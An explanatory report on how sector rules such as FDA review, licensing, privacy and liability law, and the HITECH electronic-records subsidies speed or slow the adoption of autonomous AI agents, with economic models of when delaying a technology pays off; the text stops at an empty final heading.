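# Sector regulation and the pace of autonomous AI deployment

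## How sector rules change the speed of AI adoption

Sector regulation is the set of rules that governments write for one field, such as medicine, banking or road transport. Rules for AI in general, such as the European Union's AI Act, are separate and mostly newer. Sector rules usually predate the AI systems they now cover, and many apply to those systems without mentioning them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that the rules in finance "govern the decision, not the technology". A lender, for example, has to give reasons for refusing a loan whether a clerk or a model made the decision.

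Sector rules affect diffusion, the spread of a technology through organisations and the public, which can come decades after its invention. Electronic medical records date from the 1970s, but only 41 percent of US hospitals had adopted a basic system by 2005, according to Miller and Tucker's *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (2008). A rate limiter is a rule or cost that changes the speed of diffusion, whether or not it changes how far the technology finally spreads.

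AI that acts on its own doesn't fit easily into these rules, because much regulation assumes that a human user stands between an AI system and its effects on the world. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that agents break that assumption by definition.

### From advice to action

When a patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for two years needs a new prescription, software can be used in three ways. It can inform, by showing a doctor the recent readings and kidney tests so that the doctor can decide what to do. It can recommend a 90-day renewal at the same dose, which the doctor accepts or refuses. Or it can act, by checking the record and sending the renewal to the pharmacy without a doctor reviewing it before the patient collects the tablets. Only software that acts in this way is an autonomous agent, an AI system that takes actions toward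 a goal without a person approving each one. A doctor may still audit a sample of its decisions or have the power to switch it off.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026), which regulates drugs and medical devices, put a similar ladder out for public comment in August 2026. In the agency's examples, reported by the trade publication MedTech Dive, a score that predicts a future cardiovascular event ranks lowest, software that directs a specific action ranks higher, and software that acts alone ranks highest. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists "prescribing medication" among the highest-ranked actions. The FDA pairs the ladder with a second scale for the consequences of relying on a wrong output. An agent that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat may therefore carry a different risk from one that starts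 clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, though both act alone.

Definitions of "autonomous" vary. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes US doctors use to report their services, applies the word to any software that reaches a clinical conclusion unaided. At Level I of the scheme in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, a physician must still accept or reject the software's advice. At Level II, the software must give the physician a reasonable chance to cancel an action before it happens. At Level III, it starts treatment and continues unless a physician intervenes. In this report's terms, Level I software only recommends, while Levels II and III describe agents, because the action goes ahead if the physician does nothing.

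An AI system's autonomy is also separate from its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, since developers can make even a very capable agent consult its user before every step. A regulator can impose the same restraint. Utah is running a trial in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Removing that condition would turn the software from a recommender into an agent without any change to its code.

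### The instruments of regulation

A rule can stop a use of AI, raise its cost, fund it, or steer developers and buyers toward one version of a product. The same rule often does several of these at once.

The most familiar way sector rules slow adoption is premarket review, in which a regulator examines a product before the maker may sell it. The review delays all use and adds a cost that outlasts the delay. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, measured that cost for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. The FDA required proof that a stent was effective as well as safe, while the European Union required proof only of safety. Published trials of FDA-approved stents had 1,313 patients on average, against 280 for stents sold only in Europe, and the larger trials lasted about nine months longer. At an industry estimate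 of $1.6 million a month, the extra time comes to roughly $14 million per device. A large manufacturer can absorb that cost, but it may keep a small one from entering the market.

Professional licensing governs who may perform an act, whatever tools they use. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions. This blocks the version of the renewal software that renews prescriptions itself, but not the versions that only inform or recommend. Governments can also lift such a barrier quickly. Utah waived its requirements for the trial, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Lawyers call this a regulatory sandbox, in which a government waives or relaxes rules for a limited time to allow a supervised trial.

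Certification is an official finding that a product meets listed criteria. Vendors can often legally sell products without it, but once public money goes only to buyers of certified products, few customers will want anything else. Vendors across the industry then design their products to meet the criteria, so certification influences product design more than it keeps products off the market.

Public payment affects adoption through the buyer. The largest example in this field is the federal subsidy Congress created in 2009 for electronic health records (EHRs), the software clinics and hospitals use to keep patients' records and order tests and drugs. Billing codes are a less direct form of support. A code does not oblige an insurer to pay, but it gives a clinic a standard way to request payment. The American Medical Association's code set had one code for an AI service in 2021, and its panel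 has since accepted 43, according to the association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Those codes cover uses from cardiology to insulin dosing.

Data-access rules matter because an AI agent can act only on the data it can read. A pharmacy's dispensing history shows which tablets a patient collected. A full health record may also include kidney tests and blood-pressure readings, which can show that a drug is now lowering the patient's blood pressure too much. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains this difference. Interoperability is the ability of different record systems to exchange data and use what they receive. Information blocking is the legal term for practices that unreasonably interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information.

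Privacy laws can slow adoption. Miller and Tucker followed 2,910 US hospitals and compared states that restricted hospitals' disclosure of patient information with states that had no such laws. The laws cut adoption of electronic records by 24 percent overall, or 11 percent per three-year period in the published version that INFORMS summarised in *State Privacy Rules Reduce Electronic Medical Sharing by 24%* (2009). In states without these laws, one hospital's adoption raised a neighbour's chance of adopting by about 7 percent, because the two could then exchange records. In states with them, this effect almost disappeared. The laws also steered hospitals' choice of software, making them less likely to pick systems compatible with their neighbours'.

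States with strict privacy laws may differ from others in many ways, so Miller and Tucker isolated the part of the laws that reflected residents' taste for privacy, using sign-ups to the "Do Not Call" list and opposition to national identity cards. A weakness of this method is that people who dislike data sharing may hold hospitals back directly, regardless of the law. However, Miller and Tucker found no significant effect on software that gains nothing from being shared, as one would expect if the laws worked by making exchange harder.

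Liability rules decide who pays when something goes wrong, and they can deter adoption of a technology without mentioning it. *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) studied hospitals from 1994 to 2007. When some states made it easier to use electronic records in lawsuits, hospitals there became one-third less likely to adopt them, and small hospitals were deterred most. The paper describes a malpractice case in which a patient left quadriplegic by surgery first blamed the surgeon. The suit changed direction after a time-stamp in the electronic record cast doubt on whether the anaesthesiologist had been in the room throughout. An AI agent that logs every step would leave a longer record than any system of that period.

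The line between regulated and unregulated products can also steer what developers build. When the FDA decides whether software for clinicians counts as a medical device, one factor it considers is whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces and directs it, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A developer who wants to avoid device review therefore has a reason to build the version that informs, even if the version that acts would work just as well.

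### When rules speed adoption

Subsidies do not always suffice to speed up the adoption of a technology. *Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care* (Simmons, 2016) describes a study by Idris Adjerid and colleagues of health information exchanges, the networks through which health care providers share records. Between 2004 and 2009, some US states offered incentives for these networks, some passed privacy rules, and some did both. Incentives alone produced no measurable gain, and privacy rules alone set the networks back. States that combined incentives with a requirement for patients' consent saw an 11 percent net increase in the likelihood that a local health care market had a working exchange. Because states chose their own laws, part of the gain may reflect a greater existing interest in sharing records. Even so, the result suggests that privacy rules do not always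 slow adoption.

Settling who is liable can have a similar effect. A clinic can estimate what a purchase will cost if it knows the software vendor will pay for a wrong renewal, but may prefer to wait if it doesn't know who will. Miller and Tucker recommend clearer court procedures for electronic records for much the same reason: doctors should know how much extra risk they run, rather than have to treat it as unquantifiable. But clarity helps adopters only when they can accept the answer. In Miller and Tucker's own data, adoption fell under state rules that clearly required hospitals to hand over electronic documents.

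### Three accounts of what delay does

The argument for a slower pace is that it provides a safety margin, meaning that finding faults or building safeguards before wide use reduces expected harm. The view that safety rules put useful speed limits on AI in high-stakes work depends on this argument. Stents provide unusually good evidence for it because European doctors were using two groups of new stents at the same time, only one of which was going through the large trials that the FDA required. Grennan and Town found that the quality of both groups was about equally uncertain at the start. Use of the stents in trials then became steadier and rose, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the results. Use of the others did neither, and they detected practically no learning from everyday experience. In their model, patients and manufacturers together do best when trials run at least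 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, which is statistically indistinguishable from US policy.

That result is strong but narrow. Both regimes had a safety standard, so the comparison is about how well stents worked and cannot show what happens without safety rules. The knowledge gained during the wait came from the trials, not from the delay itself. European hospitals learned little from ordinary use, partly because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome. Software can record its own decisions, which makes postmarket monitoring (checking how a product performs once in use) a more serious alternative to trials. Grennan and Town estimate that welfare would rise by 15 to 18 percent if monitoring produced as much information as trials at no extra cost. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled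 Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is now asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

Critics of strict sector rules say they cause risk displacement, in which an activity and its hazards move to a place, use or sector with weaker rules. If the law forbids an AI agent to renew prescriptions, patients will still want renewals and may ask a general chatbot whether it is safe to stop their tablets. The developer may also launch in another country. Stent makers, many of them American, typically launched in Europe first. If risk moves in this way, society still suffers the harm but loses the supervision, which would make the strict rule worse than a mild one. Regulators can also miss risks that arise in the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators assume a firm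 understands and controls the systems it uses, when with autonomous AI much of that knowledge and control lies with its suppliers.

It is also possible that delay mostly withholds benefits. Doctronic argues in Medical Economics (2026) that a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets and cannot get an appointment for three weeks may skip doses, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack. The company has a product to sell, but the mechanism is real, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also identifies provider shortages and cost as obstacles for patients. The stent figures also show how caution limits access. European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from and American doctors 11, and the models that did reach the United States arrived ten months later.

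One set of rules for one device slowed access, produced knowledge and sent early use abroad. These three accounts are compatible, and the disagreement is over how large each effect was.

### Questions for each case

Measuring how much a rule or payment changed the pace of adoption requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. A slow rollout under a strict rule is weak evidence that the rule caused the delay. For example, electronic records took three decades to reach 41 percent of hospitals, but privacy laws cannot explain most of that time, because only about half of US states had such laws covering hospitals in 2002. Cost and doctors' resistance also slowed adoption. The best evidence available comes from comparing similar places under different rules, and for many AI agents nobody has made these comparisons yet.

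Showing that the time gained was useful requires specific examples of what people learned or fixed, such as a trial that reported results, a fault that engineers found and repaired, or a new safeguard. Months in which a product sat in a queue and nobody tested it count only as delay.

Another question is what happened to the activity in the meantime. It may have stopped, people may have kept doing it themselves, or it may have moved to a state, country or type of product with lighter supervision. This is usually the hardest of the three questions to answer, because places with weak rules tend to keep poor records. During the years covered by the stent study, the European Union, where the new devices went first, had no public database of device launches or recalls.

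## When a delay makes a technology safer

The wait for stents in the United States was useful because researchers were running trials in the meantime. In economists' more general models, whether to wait for a risky technology depends heavily on how people learn that it does harm. Waiting is often wise if they learn this as time passes, but if they can learn it only by using the technology, they may know no more after a delay than they did before.

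### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses, such as spreading disinformation or helping cyberattackers, an outcome the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster strikes, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back. The paper's example is secondary education, where schools may be unable to get rid of language models even after it becomes clear that students learn less with them.

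The results depend on two assumptions. The first is that damage grows in proportion to the technology's quality, since a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it. The second is that society learns about the risk at a rate that does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. If there is a disaster, the chance that it comes to light is constant, about 5 percent a year in Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, so each quiet year makes it a little less likely that there is one. If people initially believe there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, their estimate should fall to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and 3 percent after 40.

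The model then asks what a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would do. Write N and O for what a sector would produce today with the new and the old technology. In the simplest version, the sector should switch when

N − O > μ × λ × η × [O ÷ (ρ − g) + (δ − 1) × N ÷ (ρ − G)]

The left side is the immediate gain. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster exists, λ is the yearly rate at which an existing disaster strikes, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck with the technology. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's permanently lost output plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output, where δ is damage as a multiple of that output. The planner discounts the future at rate ρ, and g and G are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

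This condition explains why the best adoption path is gradual. If every sector switched at once and a disaster followed, many would be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and N rises relative to O, so sectors with higher potential damage meet the condition one after another. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a technology whose damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors using it could not abandon it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent, but almost 60 years if the new one grows at 3.8 percent.

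Counterintuitively, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because future damage grows along with the technology. With a discount rate of 4 percent, ρ − G shrinks from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2, which gives the damage term in the bracket seven times as much weight. Most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology also lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little.

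Adoption of the faster technology should still start earlier, because it overtakes the old one sooner. With these numbers, the condition implies that the safest sectors should adopt it after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower technology. Only the dangerous sectors should wait longer. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster growth calls for faster adoption.

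None of these figures is a forecast. The 20 percent starting probability is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and Acemoglu and Lensman say nobody knows the true values with any confidence. The useful part is the set of conditions under which waiting helps: the potential damage is large, switching back is difficult, and new information keeps coming in during the delay.

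### Why one rule for every sector falls short

Without regulation, firms in this model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage they cause. A tax on using the technology would slow them down. But if the tax is the same for all sectors, the firms that expect to bear the least damage themselves will still adopt first, and their sectors may not be the ones where adoption does the least damage to society.

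Suppose a disaster in social media would cost the platforms twice their output and society five times that output, while a disaster in hospitals would cost three times their output, all of it borne by the hospitals. Society would want hospitals to adopt AI first. But if both sectors face the same tax, whatever its rate, the platforms adopt first, and raising the tax to delay them delays the hospitals even longer.

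In theory, a separate tax for each sector solves the problem. The tax should be highest where the technology is hard to withdraw and where firms bear little of the harm it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date while leaving other sectors free to use it. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it is closer to a temporary ban with exemptions than to a supervised waiver like Utah's. They prove that some version of this policy is always better than leaving firms unregulated.

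This is a fairly good argument for sector regulation, but it has two large gaps. A regulator has to know roughly how much harm each sector could do, which is often what it is trying to find out. The model also assumes that when a sector is banned from using the technology, its customers do without it instead of turning to an unregulated substitute.

### Learning by using

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) challenges the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that people can discover harm without using the technology, which he calls "lab learning". His alternative is learning by doing. In his two-period model, a regulator chooses how much of the possible use to allow in the first period. If the technology is harmful, the chance that the harm shows up equals the share of use allowed. If the regulator allows no use, it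 learns nothing before the second period.

The ability to withdraw a technology favours deploying it quickly. Suppose full use brings 10 units of benefit per period and, if the technology is harmful, 40 units of damage. A regulator that puts the chance of harm at 20 percent expects a net gain of 2 units in the first period and also learns whether the technology is harmful, so it has no reason to delay.

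Even a somewhat pessimistic regulator should allow full use. If the chance of harm is μ, full use is worth 10 − 40μ in the first period. In the second, the regulator keeps the technology only if it proved safe, which is worth 10 × (1 − μ). Ignoring any discount for time, the total is 20 − 50μ, which is positive when the chance of harm is below 40 percent. Between 25 and 40 percent, the first period brings an expected loss, but full use is still worthwhile because it reveals whether the technology is safe.

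When nobody can withdraw the technology, some caution is justified again. If x is the share of use allowed at the start in the 20 percent case, the first period is worth 2x. In the second, the technology is safe with 80 percent probability and brings 10, which contributes 8. A harmful technology that went unnoticed spreads everywhere and loses 30, which contributes −6 × (1 − x). A harmful technology that people noticed stays at its original share, which contributes −6x². The sum is 2 + 8x − 6x², which is highest when x is two-thirds, whereas a regulator with no way to learn would have allowed full use.

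At a 26 percent chance of harm, the best opening level under the same calculation is just under half of full use, whereas a regulator that could not learn from use would allow none. Being able to learn from use therefore leads a mildly pessimistic regulator to allow more use at first, and an optimistic one to proceed more slowly.

The right model depends on the product. Gans thinks lab learning works where a product behaves the same way in a test as in the market, as drugs and building materials mostly do. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A trial of a prescription agent could measure how often the agent picks the wrong dose, but it would be much worse at showing whether doctors stop checking renewals once the agent has been right for a year.

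Reversibility can also change over time. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, accepts that most learning comes from use but points out that a growing industry gains political power, which it can use to block later restrictions. By the time a regulator knows what rule it wants, it may be unable to pass that rule. His example is the crypto industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US election cycle. One of his remedies is to give a particular agency clear authority before the industry grows, which would keep withdrawal possible without slowing early deployment.

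### A worked example

An invented example combines both kinds of learning with the displacement of risk. An agent that renews prescriptions yields 10 units of benefit a year. There is a 20 percent chance that it has a hidden defect that causes 40 units of harm a year. The regulator looks two years ahead and can either allow the agent now or require a year of testing first.

Before anything is known about the defect, the expected value of a year of use is 10 − (0.2 × 40) = 2. If the defect exists, a year of use produces a net loss of 40 − 10 = 30, which withdrawing the agent before the second year would avoid. The chance that the defect exists is one in five, so the expected value of being certain to detect it by then is 0.2 × 30 = 6.

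Let r be the chance that the first year of use exposes an existing defect and the agent is withdrawn. Deploying now is worth 2 in the first year and 2 + 6r in the second, or 4 + 6r in total.

Let q be the chance that a year of testing exposes the defect. Delay yields nothing in the first year and 2 + 6q in the second, for a total value of 2 + 6q.

Delay is therefore worthwhile only if 2 + 6q is at least 4 + 6r, which means that q − r must be at least 1/3. To make up for the lost year, testing must be more likely than use to catch the defect by about 33 percentage points. If testing and use are equally likely to catch it, delay loses 2.

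Now suppose that during the delay a share s of the use moves to a channel with the same benefit and twice the harm, such as a general chatbot that patients consult about their tablets. Full use of that channel would be worth 10 − (0.2 × 80) = −6 a year, so delay loses a further 6s. The condition becomes

q − r ≥ 1/3 + s

If testing catches 90 percent of defects and use catches 50 percent, delay is worth 7.4 and deployment is worth 7. If a tenth of the use moves to the worse channel, the value of delay falls to 6.8 and deployment becomes the better choice. If more than two-thirds of the use moves, deployment is better even if testing catches every defect.

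The definition of r covers both exposing the defect and getting the agent out of use. If a year of use would reveal the defect 80 percent of the time, but hospitals could remove the agent in only half of those cases, r is 0.4. Removal isn't a problem during testing because nobody depends on the product yet. The case for delay is therefore stronger when an agent in use is hard to remove, and weaker when good incident reporting and an easy way to switch the agent off raise r.

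The example leaves out a good deal, and some of the omissions matter as much as the numbers:

- **Later years.** Over eleven years, if all the learning happened in the first, the threshold without displacement would fall from 1/3 to 1/30, because better knowledge would pay off ten times. But use keeps producing information after the first year, which pushes the threshold back up.
- **Repair.** If engineers can fix a defect instead of withdrawing the agent, catching it is worth 8 rather than 6, and the threshold falls to 1/4.
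- **False alarms.** A test that wrongly rejects 10 percent of sound agents costs 0.8 in expected value, twice the advantage that delay had in the case above.
- **The kind of harm.** The example adds up convenience and injury in the same units, and it ignores who suffers. A regulator may reasonably give extra weight to deaths or to very large losses.
- **What displaced use does next.** Some patients may stay with the chatbot after the agent becomes legal. Their use might also reveal the defect.

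A regulator can also allow a limited release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyses a two-stage policy in which the regulator either permits release or first requires a test on a limited number of users. If a test is required, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release or withdraw the product. In the paper's model, this policy achieves the best outcome for society, while taxes generally do not. Developers are more optimistic about their products than everyone else, and the regulator cannot set the tax correctly without knowing how optimistic they are.

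In the worked example, a pilot covering a tenth of patients earns 0.2 in the first year. It is worth 2.2 + 6p, where p is the chance that the pilot catches the defect. That beats full deployment if p exceeds r by at least 0.3. A pilot that staff watch closely might meet this condition, since ordinary use often goes unwatched, but a small pilot could easily miss a rare defect. Guerreiro and his co-authors model the same problem by making the chance of learning anything depend on the number of users.

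Companies sometimes limit releases voluntarily. The paper cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release.

### Is adoption already slow where mistakes are costly?

All of these models treat the pace of adoption as something a regulator chooses. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the pace is already slow in high-stakes work. The essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used the methods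 behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for the slow pace. They describe "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" in consequential tasks, often enforced by regulators such as the FDA, and expect adoption there to stay slow.

The health-records company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when Epic validated it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Epic had trained the model on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on the doctor's own diagnosis.

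The case supports caution about putting such tools into every hospital at once. It also supports Gans's argument, because the company's tests missed the fault and hospital use revealed it. In the worked example's terms, q was low, so another year of the same testing would probably have been wasted.

There is less evidence that regulation causes the slowness. A list of the old-fashioned tools institutions use does not show what they would have used under other rules. Cost, habit and the poor performance of newer tools could explain much of the slowness. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call for more research into its causes.

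*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, disputes the claim that adoption is slow. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training to install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The paper cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

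Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a guide on their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that such adoption figures mix risky uses with mundane ones. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but it counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. They added that malpractice liability and professional codes discourage doctors from handing decisions over to AI.

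These numbers are old and concern advice, so they are not conclusive evidence of how fast agents that act will spread. Still, the objection is right that official adoption figures miss doctors and patients who type cases into general chatbots, a use that device regulation barely covers. Approved products can spread slowly while everything else spreads fast, which would mean a large s in the worked example.

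The AI Futures Project also argues that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, along with governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can use their newest models immediately. If those models speed up AI research, rules for hospitals and banks will do little to slow the most important changes.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the obstacles to deploying AI lie outside the technology, so better models cannot remove them. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. The disagreement between the two camps depends mainly on whether that will happen, and sector regulation has little bearing on that question.

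*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that adoption may be slow but denies that this makes AI normal. It argues that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". A slow transformation could still be unlike any earlier one. That seems right about AI's eventual importance. But sector regulators can influence institutions, so institutional slowness matters a great deal to anyone asking what rules can achieve.

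### Slow adoption is not a defence against misuse

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economic half of the argument and rejected the safety half. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, prompted Kapoor and Narayanan to separate the two in an essay of May 2026, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

Kapoor and Narayanan explain that their argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion. Companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new capability changes the labour market. An attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse rests instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how well society can build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

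Delaying an AI prescription agent limits how many patients its mistakes can affect, and it may give engineers time to find those mistakes. It doesn't stop a criminal from using a different model to break into a hospital's network. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute lists hospitals and power grids among today's poorly defended systems. It recommends testing their defences with AI, paying researchers to report security flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA and similar materials.

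Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience has its own weakness, since it requires many agencies and organisations to spend money and work together. They call the US government's record on this underwhelming. They expect restrictions on access to the most capable models to gain at most a few months, because freely available models catch up. Those months are worth having if hospitals use them to fix their systems. A rule that only holds back hospitals' own AI agents doesn't fix those systems, and it could slow the arrival of agents that help defend their networks.

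## Paying hospitals to adopt electronic records, 2009 to 2015

The US Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act in February 2009, as part of an economic stimulus package, to speed up the adoption of electronic health records. The act offered hospitals and doctors money to adopt the records and, from 2015, cut federal payments to those that had not.

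The government expected most hospitals to adopt electronic records eventually, even without the payments. Blumenthal and Tavenner (2010), officials in charge of the programme, called widespread use "inevitable" in *The "Meaningful Use" Regulation for Electronic Health Records*. The Congressional Budget Office (2009), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, predicted that 45 percent of hospitals would have suitable systems by 2019 without the law and 70 percent with it. But it expected nearly universal adoption within 25 years even if Congress did nothing.

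### Who received the money

The payments came through Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes. Acute-care hospitals could collect from both. Children's and cancer hospitals could collect only from Medicaid, and psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals could collect from neither, according to the American Hospital Association (2016).

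The Congressional Research Service's *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act* sets out the formula for Medicare's payments to hospitals. Medicare started with $2 million, added $200 for each patient discharged from the 1,150th to the 23,000th, and multiplied the sum by the share of the hospital's care that went to Medicare patients. A hospital with 10,000 discharges and a Medicare share of 40 percent would get about $1.5 million in its first year, then 75, 50 and 25 percent of that amount in the next three years, for a total of about $3.8 million. Medicaid used a similar formula for acute-care hospitals where it covered at least 10 percent of patients. Small rural "critical access" hospitals had their own Medicare formula, based on what their systems cost.

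Doctors could receive up to $44,000 from Medicare over five years, including $18,000 in the first year, if they started using electronic records by 2012. Medicare paid nothing to those who started after 2014. Doctors with many Medicaid patients could instead choose Medicaid's programme, which paid up to $63,750 over six years.

The penalties began in 2015. For doctors who didn't qualify, Medicare cut fees by 1 percent that year, 2 percent in 2016 and 3 percent in 2017. Hospitals that didn't qualify lost a quarter of the annual increase in their Medicare rates in 2015, half in 2016 and three-quarters from 2017. A hospital or doctor could get an exemption for hardship, such as poor internet access in a rural area, for up to five years.

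By September 2018, the programme had paid out $38.4 billion, according to *Promoting Interoperability (PI) Program Active Registrations* (2018) from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid. About $21.8 billion went to 5,007 hospitals, an average of $4.3 million each, and $16.6 billion went to doctors and other professionals. More than two-thirds of the hospital money was for the first three years, 2011 to 2013.

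### What counted as meaningful use

Congress wanted to pay for records that staff used, so it made most payments conditional on "meaningful use". The law defined this loosely, as using a certified system in a meaningful way, exchanging data to improve care, and reporting quality measures. CMS set the specific requirements and planned to raise them in three stages.

For Stage 1, CMS first proposed 23 objectives for hospitals. After more than 2,000 public comments, it instead required them to meet 14 "core" objectives and five of their choice from a "menu" of ten (American Hospital Association, 2010). The core requirements included entering medication orders electronically and reporting on 15 measures of quality. The Institute of Medicine's *Summary Overview of Meaningful Use Objectives* (2011) also lists a review of security risks and at least one clinical decision support rule, which automatically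 prompts the doctor.

Stage 2 had 16 core objectives, according to AJMC, a journal on managed care. They included letting patients view, download and send their own health information. Stage 3 was meant to raise the requirements again.

Medicaid made an exception for the first payment, which required a provider only to adopt, install or upgrade a certified system, with no test of how it was used. CMS's *Promoting Interoperability (PI) Program Medicaid Incentive Payments* (2018) shows that payments for this step made up $7.2 billion, more than half, of the $13.1 billion Medicaid had paid by October 2018.

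Only certified products counted under either programme. Hospitals and doctors reported their own compliance, and a certificate gave CMS some assurance that their software could do what they reported. In January 2010 the government published the first certification criteria in the Federal Register (2010), its official journal of rules, listing the capabilities a record system needed to support Stage 1. A hospital that kept an uncertified system gave up the payments and later faced the penalties.

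### How much faster did hospitals adopt?

Adoption rose quickly after 2009, but it was already rising before then. The two main studies differ considerably in their estimates of how much the payments increased adoption.

Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and Ashish Jha of Harvard published the larger study in 2017. They compared 4,268 hospitals eligible for the payments with 851 ineligible ones. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and by 14.2 points a year from 2011 to 2015, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*. Among ineligible hospitals, growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points a year.

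Adler-Milstein and Jha used a method called difference-in-differences. It treats the change among ineligible hospitals as an estimate of what would have happened to the eligible ones without the programme:

(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 points a year

The published estimate is that the programme raised adoption among eligible hospitals by 7.9 percentage points a year, which implies that adoption would have grown by about 6.3 points a year without it. Adoption among these hospitals was 15 percent in 2010, according to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, so without the programme it would have reached about 47 percent in 2015. The actual figure that year was around 86 percent. If growth had continued at 6.3 points a year, reaching that level would have taken about six more years.

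Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, found a much smaller effect. They studied independent hospitals, since a parent company may decide for the hospitals in a chain. All the hospitals in their sample were eligible for payments, but some could expect much larger payments than others relative to their operating costs. If the payments affected adoption, the hospitals with more to gain should have adopted faster once the law passed.

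A payment worth 1 percent of a hospital's yearly operating costs raised its chance of adopting electronic records in a given year by about 12 percent. The size of the expected payment had no such effect from 2006 to 2008, which suggests that hospitals expecting larger payments weren't already adopting faster for other reasons. Dranove and his co-authors also based their estimates of expected payments on the patients each hospital had before the law, so hospitals couldn't distort the result by admitting more Medicare or Medicaid patients.

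Adoption among independent hospitals rose from 48 percent in 2008 to 77 percent in 2011. Dranove and colleagues estimate that it would have reached 67 percent without the payments, so the payments caused about a third of the rise. They also estimate that adoption would have reached 77 percent without the payments two years later, in 2013.

### Why the two answers differ

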